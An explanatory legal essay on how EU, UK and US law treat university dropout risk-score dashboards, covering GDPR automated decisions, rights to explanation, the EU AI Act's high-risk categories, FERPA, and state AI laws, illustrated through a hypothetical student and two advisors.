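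The judges held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, because otherwise nobody would be responsible. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes their warning that treating the score as mere preparation would leave a gap in legal protection, and their observation that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the judges also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so the individual doesn't have to invoke it.

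Suppose Lena's university lets advisors decide whether students with two failed courses may enrol again, and the dashboard has flagged 100 such students. Suppose also that two advisors, Anna and Ben, each work through a list like this.

Anna opens each record and phones the student. She learns that Lena spent a week in hospital, and she treats the score as one fact among several. She refuses 35 of the 100.

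Ben refuses 97 of the 100 in an afternoon. If the flags are as accurate as in the model described earlier, about 52 of the 100 would have stayed and succeeded, so he has turned away at least 49 students who would have done well.

Anna's decisions are very likely outside Article 22. Ben's are probably inside it, because his involvement is hardly meaningful and a flag almost always leads to refusal. The university would then need one of the three exceptions. It couldn't easily argue that automation was necessary, since Anna does the same job without it. Consent would be doubtful for the reasons above. Unless a national law authorised the practice, the university would be breaking the rule, even though it never intended to automate decisions.

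SCHUFA may not apply directly to a university, because the ruling concerned two separate organisations and a university that builds its own model is only one. A vendor that scores students on the university's instructions also differs from a credit agency with its own business. But the gap that worried the judges doesn't arise inside one university, which is responsible for both the score and the decision. The older question of whether the human involvement was meaningful leads to the same answer about Ben.

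A third advisor who reads every record with care and still agrees with the flag 95 times out of 100 would be harder to classify, because she might be deferring to the software or the software might be good. The ruling gives no percentage. An analysis in Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the judges relied on the German court's description of how much weight the score carried, and a court would presumably look at the score's weight here too. If about half of a model's flags are wrong, 95% agreement would be hard to explain as good judgement.

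The score's legal status therefore depends on how each advisor uses it, and the university can know that only if it records overrides and the reasons for them. Given the over-reliance described earlier, a persuasive explanation could lead an advisor to work less like Anna and more like Ben. A caseload of 350 students could have the same effect.

If Ben used the list only to choose whom to phone, his habit of following it would not be a problem under Article 22, because a phone call has no significant effect.

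### What must an explanation contain?

Where Article 22 applies, Articles 13 to 15 entitle Lena to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and likely consequences of the processing for her. The CJEU interpreted that phrase in February 2025. A mobile operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and the court had to decide what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell her about it.

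The company had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, so that she could understand which of her data it had used and how. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* summarises this as an explanation in place of disclosure of the algorithm. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The judges added that it could be sufficient to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to what researchers call a counterfactual explanation.

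Under the ruling, fully disclosing an interpretable model is not always enough. If the university printed Lena's whole formula, −2.5 plus three weighted inputs, but she couldn't follow log-odds, she would still not have received meaningful information.

A SHAP chart for Lena would start at the average student's 15% and add 25 points for failed courses, 6 for the missed week and 9 for the fees. Here is how it compares with what the ruling asks for:

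| What Lena needs to know | Does the SHAP chart show it? |
|---|---|
| Which of her data the model used | Yes |
| How each item affected her score | Yes, compared with an average student |
| How different data would have changed the result | No. Paying the fees would give 40%, which the chart does not show |
| What the score predicts | No |
| How the score led to the decision, including the 50% cutoff | No |

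So the chart alone would probably fall short, but a few plain sentences would probably make it sufficient. In them, the university would have to explain that the score estimates her chance of leaving, that it flags students at 50% or more, what happened because of the flag, and which changes would have brought her score below 50%. In the sentence about fees, it should not promise that paying them would keep her enrolled.

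A black-box model raises a further doubt, because the principles a university explains must be those "actually applied". Explanation methods can give different reasons for the same prediction, as they did in the Swiss courses, so a university would be taking a legal risk if it presented one method's list as the logic of the decision. No court has yet ruled on a SHAP chart for a student, so all of this is a prediction.

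Vendors often object that the details are trade secrets. Austrian law generally let a company refuse access if answering would endanger a business secret, and Dun & Bradstreet relied on that rule, according to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The CJEU rejected such a blanket exclusion. The company must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court, which weighs the secret against the person's right of access. An Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information, according to Rijo. A university that buys its model should therefore have a contract that obliges the vendor to hand over what a court might ask for.

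These rights are clearest for the students who have an advisor like Ben. The GDPR requires information about the logic "at least" where Article 22 applies, and lawyers dispute how much further the duty goes. If Anna decides Lena's case, Lena can still ask for a copy of her personal data, including the score, and the university must still tell her that it profiles students. She has a weaker claim to the reasons. (The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation, with conditions of its own.)

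### The older dispute over a right to explanation

Before 2025, scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to explanation. In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the regulation would create one. A year later Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that no such right existed.

They pointed out that the phrase about obtaining an explanation of a decision appears in recital 71, and that recitals are not legally binding. The drafters left it out of Article 22, which mentions only human intervention, expressing a view and contesting the decision. They read "the logic involved" as a general description of how a system works, which a company could write before making any decisions. On that reading, Lena could learn that the university's model uses grades, logins and fees, but not why her own score was 55%.

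Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered that information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, who needs it to contest the decision. Lena can't tell from general information about a model whether her week in hospital counted against her.

The Dun & Bradstreet ruling largely settled the dispute over a right to explanation in favour of Selbst and Powles. The judges tied the information people must receive to their right to contest a decision, and recognised a genuine right to an explanation of both the mechanism and the result. But Wachter and her colleagues were correct that the right depends on Article 22, so a person may not be entitled to an explanation if the software doesn't take the decision.

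### The United Kingdom since February 2026

The United Kingdom has loosened its rule on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Rijo. Organisations may now automate significant decisions if they provide safeguards, and stricter limits remain only where special categories of data are involved. The safeguards, which resemble the EU's, require organisations to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

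The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. Anyone applying that test must consider, among other things, how far profiling led to the decision. So a British court could well reach the same conclusion about Ben as an EU court would, but the consequences would differ:

- In the EU, the university would need a contract, a law or explicit consent, and would probably have none of them.
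- In Britain, it could carry on if it told the refused students what had happened and gave them a real chance to challenge it.
- If the British model used disability status or ethnicity as an input, the university would face much tighter limits, close to those in the EU.

British universities therefore have a new reason to keep such inputs out of their models, whatever they decide about fairness. They must still follow the rules on lawful basis, purpose, minimisation and impact assessment, and students keep the right to object. British courts may take account of the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings but are not bound by them, because both came after Britain left the EU's legal system.

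In 2020 the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published *Explaining decisions made with AI* with the Alan Turing Institute. This guidance predates the Act but is still a useful checklist. It describes six kinds of explanation: the reasons for a decision, who is responsible for it, what data went into it, how the organisation kept it fair, how well the system performs and what effect it may have. Lena's SHAP chart gives her the reasons and some of the data, but nothing on the other four.

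### The EU proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that amends many digital laws at once. The Commission estimated that the package would save businesses up to €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The changes to Article 22 would have rewritten its prohibition as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed, and made clear that a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken it.

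That second change would matter to universities. Under the current strict reading, Anna's ability to make the decision by hand counts against automating it. Under the Commission's version it would not, but a university would still have to show that the decision was needed for its contract with the student.

National governments resisted the new structure. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital-rights network EDRi welcomed the structure's apparent removal from an early compromise text. An April explanatory note from the Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a text that keeps the prohibition with limited exemptions. The point about necessity remains in a recital, which would guide judges without changing the article.

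The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, after further revisions that may have changed this wording. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The main GDPR points in White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* are the definition of personal data and the use of sensitive data to train AI.

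The European Parliament has yet to adopt a position. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, counts more than 1,000 amendments there, and Rudl expects an agreed text in February 2027. A joint draft from two of Parliament's committees in June largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Parliament and the Council must then negotiate a final law. Until they finish, the existing Article 22 applies in full, and a university would be unwise to plan around the proposal.

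### What authorities have said and done about student data

Norway's expert group is unusual because it examined learning analytics specifically. The ministry's questions included whether all learning analytics amounts to profiling and how Article 22 affects it. The group included teachers, lawyers, computer scientists and a philosopher, and took evidence from student unions, universities and the national data-protection authority.

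Its members had trouble finding good examples to assess. In higher education they saw mostly administrative systems, such as learning platforms and examination software, which universities had not bought for analytics. They advised paying close attention to which decisions people make in practice and which are automated, which is the difference between Anna's case and Ben's. Student unions told them that a student is not a pupil and should not become one. School pupils in Norway have a right to close follow-up, while students have traditionally worked more independently. A university that relies on its public task can't assume that a legal duty to follow pupils closely extends to adults.

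Regulators have also taken action over several systems that judge students:

- In 2017 the French authority, CNIL, gave the higher-education ministry formal notice over Admission Post-Bac, the national platform that allocated university places. It objected that an algorithm took decisions about applicants without human intervention and that applicants could not find out how it worked. France had restricted automated decisions since 1978, so the authority didn't need the GDPR.
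- In 2020 Norway's authority announced that it intended to order the International Baccalaureate to correct grades awarded after it cancelled its exams. The grades drew partly on earlier results from each student's school, and the authority considered this unfair and inaccurate.
- In 2021 the Italian authority fined Bocconi University in Milan €200,000 over software that filmed students during online exams and marked unusual behaviour for review. Among the faults were an inadequate impact assessment and the lack of a legal basis for biometric data.
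- In 2024 the Dutch authority found that the agency which pays student grants had used a discriminatory algorithm to select students for fraud checks. It gave higher risk scores to students in vocational education and to those living close to their parents.

The Norwegian notice is the most relevant to risk scores, because the authority objected to basing a student's grade on the record of earlier students at the same school. A dropout model does something similar whenever it uses school or home district as an input. The comparison is imperfect because a grade is meant to report what a student achieved, while a risk score is presented as a forecast.

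All four systems allocated places, awarded grades or policed students. A dashboard that only prompts a phone call affects students much less, so a complaint about one would probably depend on the legal basis, the reuse of data and whether the university had told students about the score, and have little to do with Article 22.

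## Does the EU AI Act treat these dashboards as high-risk?

A dashboard is probably high-risk if it helps to decide which courses a student may take, but probably not if it only prompts staff to offer help. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, bans some AI systems and applies its strictest remaining duties to those it classes as high-risk. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), postponed those duties for AI systems used in education to 2 December 2027.

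The AI Act applies in addition to the GDPR. Whether it treats a dashboard as high-risk depends on the purpose for which the supplier offers the system, however carefully an advisor like Ben uses it. Under the GDPR, by contrast, much depends on whether he simply follows the score.

The Act covers only AI systems, meaning software that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions. Lena's formula probably qualifies, because a program worked out its weights from past student records. Commission guidelines from 2025 suggest that some plain regression models are too basic to count, but a university would be unwise to rely on that. The American dashboard that only counts each student's risk factors is probably outside the Act.

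### The four education entries

Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas. Limante (2026), in *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act and Its Implications for AI in Education*, a presentation by a legal officer at the Commission's AI Office, gives the wording of the four entries for education. They cover systems intended:

- "to determine access or admission", or to assign people to institutions
- "to evaluate learning outcomes", including when institutions use those outcomes "to steer the learning process"
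- to assess "the appropriate level of education" for a person, whether already enrolled or hoping to enter
- for "monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour of students during tests"

None of the entries in Annex III, the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, mentions dropout. The list is exhaustive, so a dashboard is high-risk only if one of the entries covers it, and the entry on monitoring students during tests clearly doesn't.

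The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) contains the most detailed official interpretation of the other three. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). No final version seems to have appeared, and one would not bind the courts. The education chapter doesn't discuss predicting dropout, so the answer has to come from its closest examples.

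### Offering tutoring

Suppose Lena's score only prompts an advisor to offer her tutoring. One argument against calling this high-risk is that the score estimates whether she will leave rather than evaluating what she has learned. The Commission also limits the learning-outcomes entry to evaluations that count towards a final result, such as a grade or a qualification. It excludes feedback during a course and names "learning analytics platforms that track student engagement and progress" among the systems that should not be high-risk.

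There is also a case for treating the dashboard as high-risk. Its score uses grades and steers what Lena does next, and the entry mentions steering. The draft lists recommending remedial modules as one use of an evaluation of learning outcomes. It also classes as high-risk the software that places students with special educational needs and recommends "the level of support required". The University of the Basque Country's *AI and high-risk uses* reads the Act broadly and counts systems that assign "support measures" as potentially sensitive.

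The case against treating the dashboard as high-risk is stronger. Lena's lecturers evaluated her learning when they marked her work, and the model only reuses their marks. The tutoring prompt also leaves her in the same courses with the same rights, whereas the special-needs software decides which programme a student enters.

But a dashboard intended to help students may still be high-risk. The draft puts software that assesses eligibility for scholarships under the access entry, because money can determine whether someone is able to study. A dashboard that chose which students get grants like Georgia State's, which clear unpaid fees, might be high-risk for the same reason.

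### Placing a student in a course

Suppose the software uses Lena's score to put her in a slower version of statistics. The Commission reads the access entry as covering assigning students to particular courses within an institution, and the level entry as covering progress along a path of study, such as a move to a higher-level course.

A vendor could fairly argue that the level entry doesn't apply, because a 55% chance of leaving doesn't measure whether Lena can handle the faster version. The access entry could still apply, because it requires no judgement of ability. One of the Commission's examples for that entry is software that assigns children to schools based on home address and whether a sibling attends.

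Under the draft, a vendor could not avoid the high-risk class by arguing that an advisor makes the final choice, because human involvement does not change what a system is for. Software that recommends a course level falls under the level entry even where teachers can override it. A placement tool would therefore very probably be high-risk, regardless of Anna's careful phone calls.

### Recommending another subject

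The hardest of the three cases is a tool like EAB's Major Explorer, which shows how a student's risk might be lower in a different subject.

The Commission excludes some software that recommends programmes from the high-risk category. One example matches school pupils to degrees by their stated preferences, and another suggests courses to students based on the interests and career goals they enter themselves. In both, the tool informs a choice that the student makes. Nobody has assigned Lena to anything either, and a change from physics to history would change her subject but not her level of study.

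Unlike in those examples, Lena's risk score comes from the university's records about her rather than her own wishes, and an advisor may present it. The draft also places a system that recommends advanced calculus to a gifted student under the level entry, so a recommendation alone can be enough. A court could reasonably decide either way. If the history department used the score to decide who may transfer in, the access entry would clearly apply.

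### One score, several uses

The provider, meaning whoever develops the system and supplies it under their own name, specifies its intended purpose. Sales material and instructions count as evidence of that purpose, so a vendor that advertises better course placement can't avoid the high-risk class by adding a line about human judgement to the manual.

If a platform combines several functions and their joint output materially influences a decision on an Annex III matter, the European Commission would treat the whole platform as one high-risk system. Separable functions can stay outside the high-risk rules. A vendor that uses one score for both phone calls and course placement risks bringing the phone calls under those rules as well. Using the scores for outreach but not in conversations about subject choice would simplify the legal position and reduce the harm from false alarms.

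A university can also make a dashboard high-risk by changing how it uses the score. If a vendor sells a score only for outreach and the university starts using it to place students, the university becomes the provider under Article 25 and takes on the provider's duties. The original vendor normally has to cooperate and supply technical documentation. Under the European Union's amendment, it has to do neither if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. The university could then be responsible for a model whose workings it has no right to see.

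### Why the exception is closed to risk scores

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt an Annex III system that poses no significant risk. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by the degree applied for.
- It improves the result of work a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, such as a lecturer's unusual marking, without replacing the human judgement.
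- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing or translating files.

An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, and Lena's score clearly meets it. A vendor of a placement tool would probably argue that the score is preparatory because the advisor decides afterwards, but that would not exempt a tool that profiles students. Under the Commission's draft, the argument also fails where a system produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case.

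Every risk score is profiling, but that alone does not make it high-risk. The profiling rule only removes the exception for systems already covered by one of the four entries on the list. The tutoring prompt also profiles Lena, but it is not high-risk if none of those entries covers it.

### What the provider and the university would owe

The provider of a high-risk dashboard has to meet its duties before the system goes into use. Four of them bear directly on the score:

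| Provider's duty | What it would mean for Lena's dashboard |
|---|---|
| Data (Article 10) | Train on records that are relevant and representative enough of the students it will score, and look for and correct bias |
| Documentation (Articles 11 and 12) | Keep a technical file, and build in automatic logs |
| Transparency (Article 13) | Give the university instructions that let advisors interpret a score, including how accurate it is |
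| Human oversight (Article 14) | Design the screen so that advisors can understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, and override it |

None of this requires an interpretable model or a SHAP chart. A provider could comply with a black box if advisors can interpret its output properly, and the error rates might help them more than a list of reasons. In education, the provider checks its own compliance without an outside inspector, then signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database.

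The university that uses the system is the deployer. It must follow the provider's instructions, keep the logs for at least six months, and watch for problems. It must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. An advisor with 350 students may have the competence, training and authority, but she would probably struggle to examine each flag. If the system makes or helps to make decisions about students, the university must tell them it is using the system. A public university must also register its use. A university that builds its own dashboard, as KU Leuven did, has the duties of both provider and deployer.

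Before first use, a public university, or a private one that provides a public service, must also assess the effects on fundamental rights. The assessment has to describe:

- how, how often and for how long the university will use the system
- which groups of students it will affect, and what harm it could do them
- who will oversee it
- what the university will do if harm occurs, including how students can complain

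The university then notifies the supervising authority. Much of this assessment overlaps with the data protection impact assessment, and the amended Article 27 lets the university reuse the relevant parts. The university needs to give more attention to discrimination and access to education here, because a dashboard could handle data properly and still push one group of students out of physics.

Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Lewis Silkin. Each member state decides how far its regulators may fine public bodies, so vendors may face a greater risk of fines than public universities.

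Providers and deployers of any AI system, including a dashboard that only prompts phone calls, must support their staff in learning to use AI. Since the 2026 amendment, they no longer have to ensure that staff reach a sufficient level of knowledge.

### Checking for bias with sensitive data

Data-protection law makes it hard for a European university to hold the ethnicity data it needs to test its scores for bias. The amendment's new Article 4a eases this problem by letting providers and deployers process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It already applies and covers systems that aren't high-risk, but it doesn't oblige deployers to check for bias.

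A university may use sensitive data such as ethnicity to check for bias only if other data, including anonymised or synthetic data, are inadequate. It must limit access to the sensitive data and delete them once it has corrected the bias. It also can't let any other party see them, so it couldn't send its students' ethnicity to the vendor. It could still run the check itself, because comparing past scores with outcomes for each group doesn't require the vendor's model.

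### Lena's right to an explanation

Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in a decision, and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the system is high-risk under Annex III, the university based the decision on the system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

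The right to an explanation under Article 86 applies even when a person makes the decision, unlike the GDPR's restriction on automated decisions. Suppose Anna and Ben both use a high-risk system intended for re-enrolment decisions. Ben's students can probably rely on the GDPR. Anna's 35 refused students mostly can't, because she weighed each case herself, but they could use Article 86. The university must provide the explanation, even if a vendor built the model.

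A SHAP chart would not be enough, because it explains the score and Lena is entitled to an explanation of the decision. Anna would have to tell Lena that the dashboard flagged her, how much weight Anna gave the flag, and what else counted, such as the two failed courses. Anna can do that only if she recorded her reasons at the time. A student who only got a phone call couldn't use Article 86, because a call has no significant effect.

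### Inferring emotions

Some dashboard features are illegal whether or not the dashboard is high-risk. Since 2 February 2025 the Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Limante notes that the ban concerns inferences from biometric data and that regulators should interpret "emotions" broadly. Software that analysed Lena's face through her webcam and reported boredom or shame to her lecturer would break the ban. Software that inferred frustration from her typing rhythm probably would too. The ban doesn't cover a model that treats a week without a login as a sign of low motivation, because the model uses no biometric data, though its inference may be just as unreliable.

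### December 2027, and systems already in use

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026. The amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, delayed them by sixteen months for AI systems used in education because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated that month. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the changes were mostly cosmetic and delayed the excessive demands on high-risk systems without reducing them.

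The start date for Article 86, the right to an explanation, is less clear. The law firm Steptoe points out that the amendment didn't move dates it doesn't address, which would mean the right has applied since August 2026. But students probably can't use it before December 2027, because the rule that makes a system high-risk was postponed.

If a provider lawfully put a dashboard on the market or into service before the high-risk duties start to apply, neither the provider nor the deployer has to meet them until its design changes significantly. The European Union clarified in 2026 that this exemption covers a type and model of system, not just the copies already sold. A private university could therefore buy an unchanged product in 2029 and have none of the high-risk duties if the vendor first sold it before December 2027. However, the 2024 Act requires systems intended for public authorities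 to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

Risk models rarely stay unchanged for that long. Retraining a model on another year's records is probably not a significant design change, but adding door-card data or replacing a regression with a neural network probably is. A vendor that trains a separate model for each university, as EAB does, would also have to show that they are the same type and model.

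## What does United States law require?

No federal statute in the United States deals specifically with automated decisions about students, and Lena would have nothing like the European rights to an explanation. If she attended a public university, a 1974 law on student records would control who may see her score, and civil-rights law would limit how the university may use her race, sex or disability. If the university were in Colorado, a state law would also cover some decisions that rely on the score, starting on 1 January 2027.

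### Is a risk score an education record?

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) binds schools and universities that receive money from the federal Department of Education, which nearly all American universities do. Once a student enters higher education, the rights belong to her, not her parents. They cover "education records", which the National Association of College and University Attorneys, following the regulations, defines as records that directly relate to a student and are maintained by the university or someone acting for it. The association stresses that many such records are not academic. Lena's unpaid bill and login history therefore count as well as her grades.

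A score attached to Lena's name directly relates to her, so it is very probably an education record if the university stores it. VKTR, a technology news site, argues that it makes no difference whether a person or an AI model created the record.

The doubtful cases depend on the meaning of "maintains". In Owasso v. Falvo (2002), the Supreme Court held that schoolwork is not an education record while a classmate is marking it. The Court suggested that a school maintains a record by keeping it in something like a filing cabinet or a permanent secure database. If a dashboard saves nothing and recalculates Lena's score whenever an advisor opens the page, the university could argue that no record exists. That argument would be weak if the score had already prompted a phone call or appeared in an advising note.

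### How a vendor gets the data without consent

FERPA normally requires a student's written consent before a university discloses her records. The main exception for dashboards covers school officials with a legitimate educational interest. A university may treat a vendor as a school official on three conditions:

- The vendor does work that the university would otherwise give to its own employees.
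- The university directly controls how the vendor uses and maintains the records.
- The vendor uses the records only for the agreed purpose and does not pass them on without permission.

The university must say in a yearly notice whom it counts as a school official. Lena may never read that notice, and nobody has to ask for her consent before the vendor scores her.

Zeide explains in *The Limits of Education Purpose Limitations* that FERPA controls who can see education records and, broadly, for what purposes. It has no equivalent of the European rule on data minimisation, so an advisor who is allowed to see Lena's file is also allowed to see a score built from her door-card records. Clarke (2026) points out that FERPA lets vendors use de-identified data relatively freely, although researchers have repeatedly re-identified students in such datasets. A vendor can therefore train a risk model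 on de-identified data from one university's students and sell the model to another university.

### What Lena can see and correct

Lena can ask to inspect her records, and the university must let her do so within 45 days. U.S. Department of Education regulations also require the university to respond to reasonable requests to explain and interpret the records. This is the closest FERPA comes to a right to an explanation. It should entitle Lena to learn that "55%, high" estimates her chance of leaving, but probably not that unpaid fees have a weight of 0.6, because the weights belong to the model and aren't part of her records. She also has no right to see her parents' financial records, so she may be unable to check a model that uses family income.

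Lena can ask the university to amend a record that is inaccurate, misleading or a violation of her privacy. If it refuses, she can have a hearing, and if she loses, she can add a statement to her file. The procedure is for correcting facts, so students can't use it to overturn a grade that the lecturer meant to give. If the registrar recorded two failed courses and Lena failed only one, the correction would lower her score from 55% to 35%. If the records are right, she probably couldn't make the university change the score by arguing that the model is poor.

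Lena can't sue over a breach, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that FERPA gives individuals no right to sue. She can complain to the Department of Education, which could withdraw the university's federal funding but has never done so with any institution. The law firm Ogletree Deakins says a recent executive order has further weakened federal enforcement, though vendors that misuse student data still risk breaking other laws.

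### A model that uses race

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, including those at private universities. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection also binds public universities. Under both, a university that treats individuals differently by race must show that its use of race is narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose.

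Suppose the university adds a weight of 0.3 for Black students to Lena's formula. Two students, one white and one Black, have each failed three courses, logged in every week and paid their fees.

| | White student | Black student |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds without race | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Added for race | 0 | 0.3 |
| Risk score | 47.5% | 55% |
| Flagged at a 50% cutoff | No | Yes |

If flagged students get tutoring, the white student misses out because of race, and if they get advice to leave physics, the Black student gets it because of race.

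In 2023 the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The case did not concern advising, but the Court's reasoning is a serious problem for this model. The majority objected to universities using race as a stereotype or as a negative factor, and the formula raises every Black student's risk by the same 0.3, regardless of circumstances. The studies described earlier found that including race improved scores little or inconsistently, so few universities could show that they need it in the model.

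The Department of Education went further in February 2025, telling universities in a letter that the ruling applied to nearly all of campus life. A federal judge struck the letter down that August because the department had not followed the required procedures, and the department dropped its appeal in January 2026. How far the ruling extends beyond admissions is therefore still a question for the courts. A race input looks very hard to defend in a tool that steers students between subjects, and risky even in one that only prompts phone calls. (Title IX similarly bans sex discrimination in education programmes that receive federal money.)

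### The same model with only proxies

Suppose the university then removes race from the data and retrains the model, and the new model gives more weight to home district and unpaid fees. Two students with the same record get the same score, but the model still flags 60% of Black students and 20% of white students.

Under Title VI and the Constitution, a student challenging these flags in court would have to prove that the university intended to discriminate. Since a 1979 Supreme Court case, this has required showing that the institution chose a policy because of its effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. A university that includes home district in its risk score because it predicts dropout is probably safe, but one that uses it as a substitute for race is not. The Justice Department warned recipients of federal money about such proxies in July 2025.

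Disparate-impact claims, which rest on unequal effect alone, now have little federal support. Title VI regulations long prohibited practices with unjustified discriminatory effects, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that only the government could enforce them. In April 2025 an executive order directed agencies to make such enforcement a low priority, and in December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its own Title VI rule on discriminatory effects. The Department of Education still has a similar rule, but it matters little in practice while the order stands. Some states still allow these claims, including Illinois, where people can sue public bodies over discriminatory effects.

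Intent also matters when a university tries to fix a gap. Some of the corrections described earlier set a different cutoff for each group. If the groups are racial, the university is again using race to decide who gets a call. It is safer to test several models that don't use race and choose an accurate one with smaller gaps. The university can still audit the results by race, because counting outcomes doesn't change how it treats anybody. American universities already report enrolment by race to the federal government, so they usually have the data that European universities lack.

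### Disability

Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act require universities to make reasonable changes for disabled students. They also restrict criteria that tend to screen out disabled people, even unintentionally. The Justice Department's December 2025 repeal concerned Title VI and did not change these rules.

Suppose a student with a chronic illness has failed two courses, owes no money and has not logged in for three weeks. Lena's formula puts his risk at 65%, but it would be 29% without the missed weeks. Calling him would raise no legal difficulty. If the university used the score to limit his courses, it would probably have to consider leaving out the weeks when he was ill.

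Universities generally may not ask applicants about disabilities before admission. After admission, they may ask in confidence about conditions that might require accommodations. The orientation survey at Mount St. Mary's, which asked about depression and learning disabilities, would be hard to justify under these rules.

### Colorado and California from January 2027

Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required organisations to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. The governor signed its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May 2026. The new act applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 and requires notices and reviews instead of impact assessments.

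The act covers a tool that "materially influences" a decision about access to education, among other fields. The tool's output must affect the outcome and be more than a trivial factor. The act exempts student support that doesn't influence such a decision, so it doesn't cover a call offering Lena tutoring.

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions also start to apply on 1 January 2027 (California Privacy Protection Agency, *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy*, 2025). According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), they apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue, and cover a tool only if no human is meaningfully involved. To count as meaningfully involved, a person must understand the output, weigh it with other information and have authority to change the decision.

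| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Public university | Probably covered | Not covered |
| Private non-profit university | Covered | Not covered |
| Large for-profit college | Covered | Covered |
| Advisor phones Lena | Outside the act | Outside the rules |
| Anna weighs the score with other facts and refuses re-enrolment | Covered if the score affected the result | Outside the rules |
| Ben follows the score and refuses re-enrolment | Covered | Covered |

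The last three rows apply only if the law covers the institution. The entry for Colorado's public universities is inferred from the act's mention of school districts' complaint procedures, which would make little sense if public bodies were exempt. Because the act protects Colorado residents, it may also cover an online university based elsewhere.

If Anna refuses Lena, the Colorado university must explain in plain language, within 30 days, what it decided and what part the tool played. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, would also require the university to give Lena her risk score and the personal data behind it if the score was among the main reasons for the refusal. A university that couldn't accurately explain the main reasons would be in breach, which is a strong argument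 against using a black-box model when the methods for explaining it disagree.

Lena could then ask for corrections to her data and, where commercially reasonable, a human review. The university could handle both through its FERPA procedures, but it would not have to correct the score itself. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, usually after giving the university 60 days to fix the violation.

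The details could still change. The department issued a revised draft on 6 October, and the attorney general must adopt final rules by 1 January. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects to the draft's presumption about when a tool materially influences a decision. He also reports that the attorney general plans to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations".

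### Federal attempts to block state laws

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and criticised Colorado's by name. An executive order can't cancel a state law. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling.

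Elon Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 act in April 2026. A federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and the state replaced the act less than three weeks later. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that the lawsuit could also delay the new act. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan still expected both states' rules to start on time.

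### Contracts and public-records requests

Where the law gives Lena no right to know how a model works, her university can still obtain the information by contract. It should do so before it signs, while the vendor still wants the sale. A useful contract would require the vendor to:

- list every input, and give notice when the list or the model changes
- report error rates for each group of the university's own students
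- supply the reasons for a score when a student, regulator or court asks
- refrain from using the records, even de-identified ones, for other products

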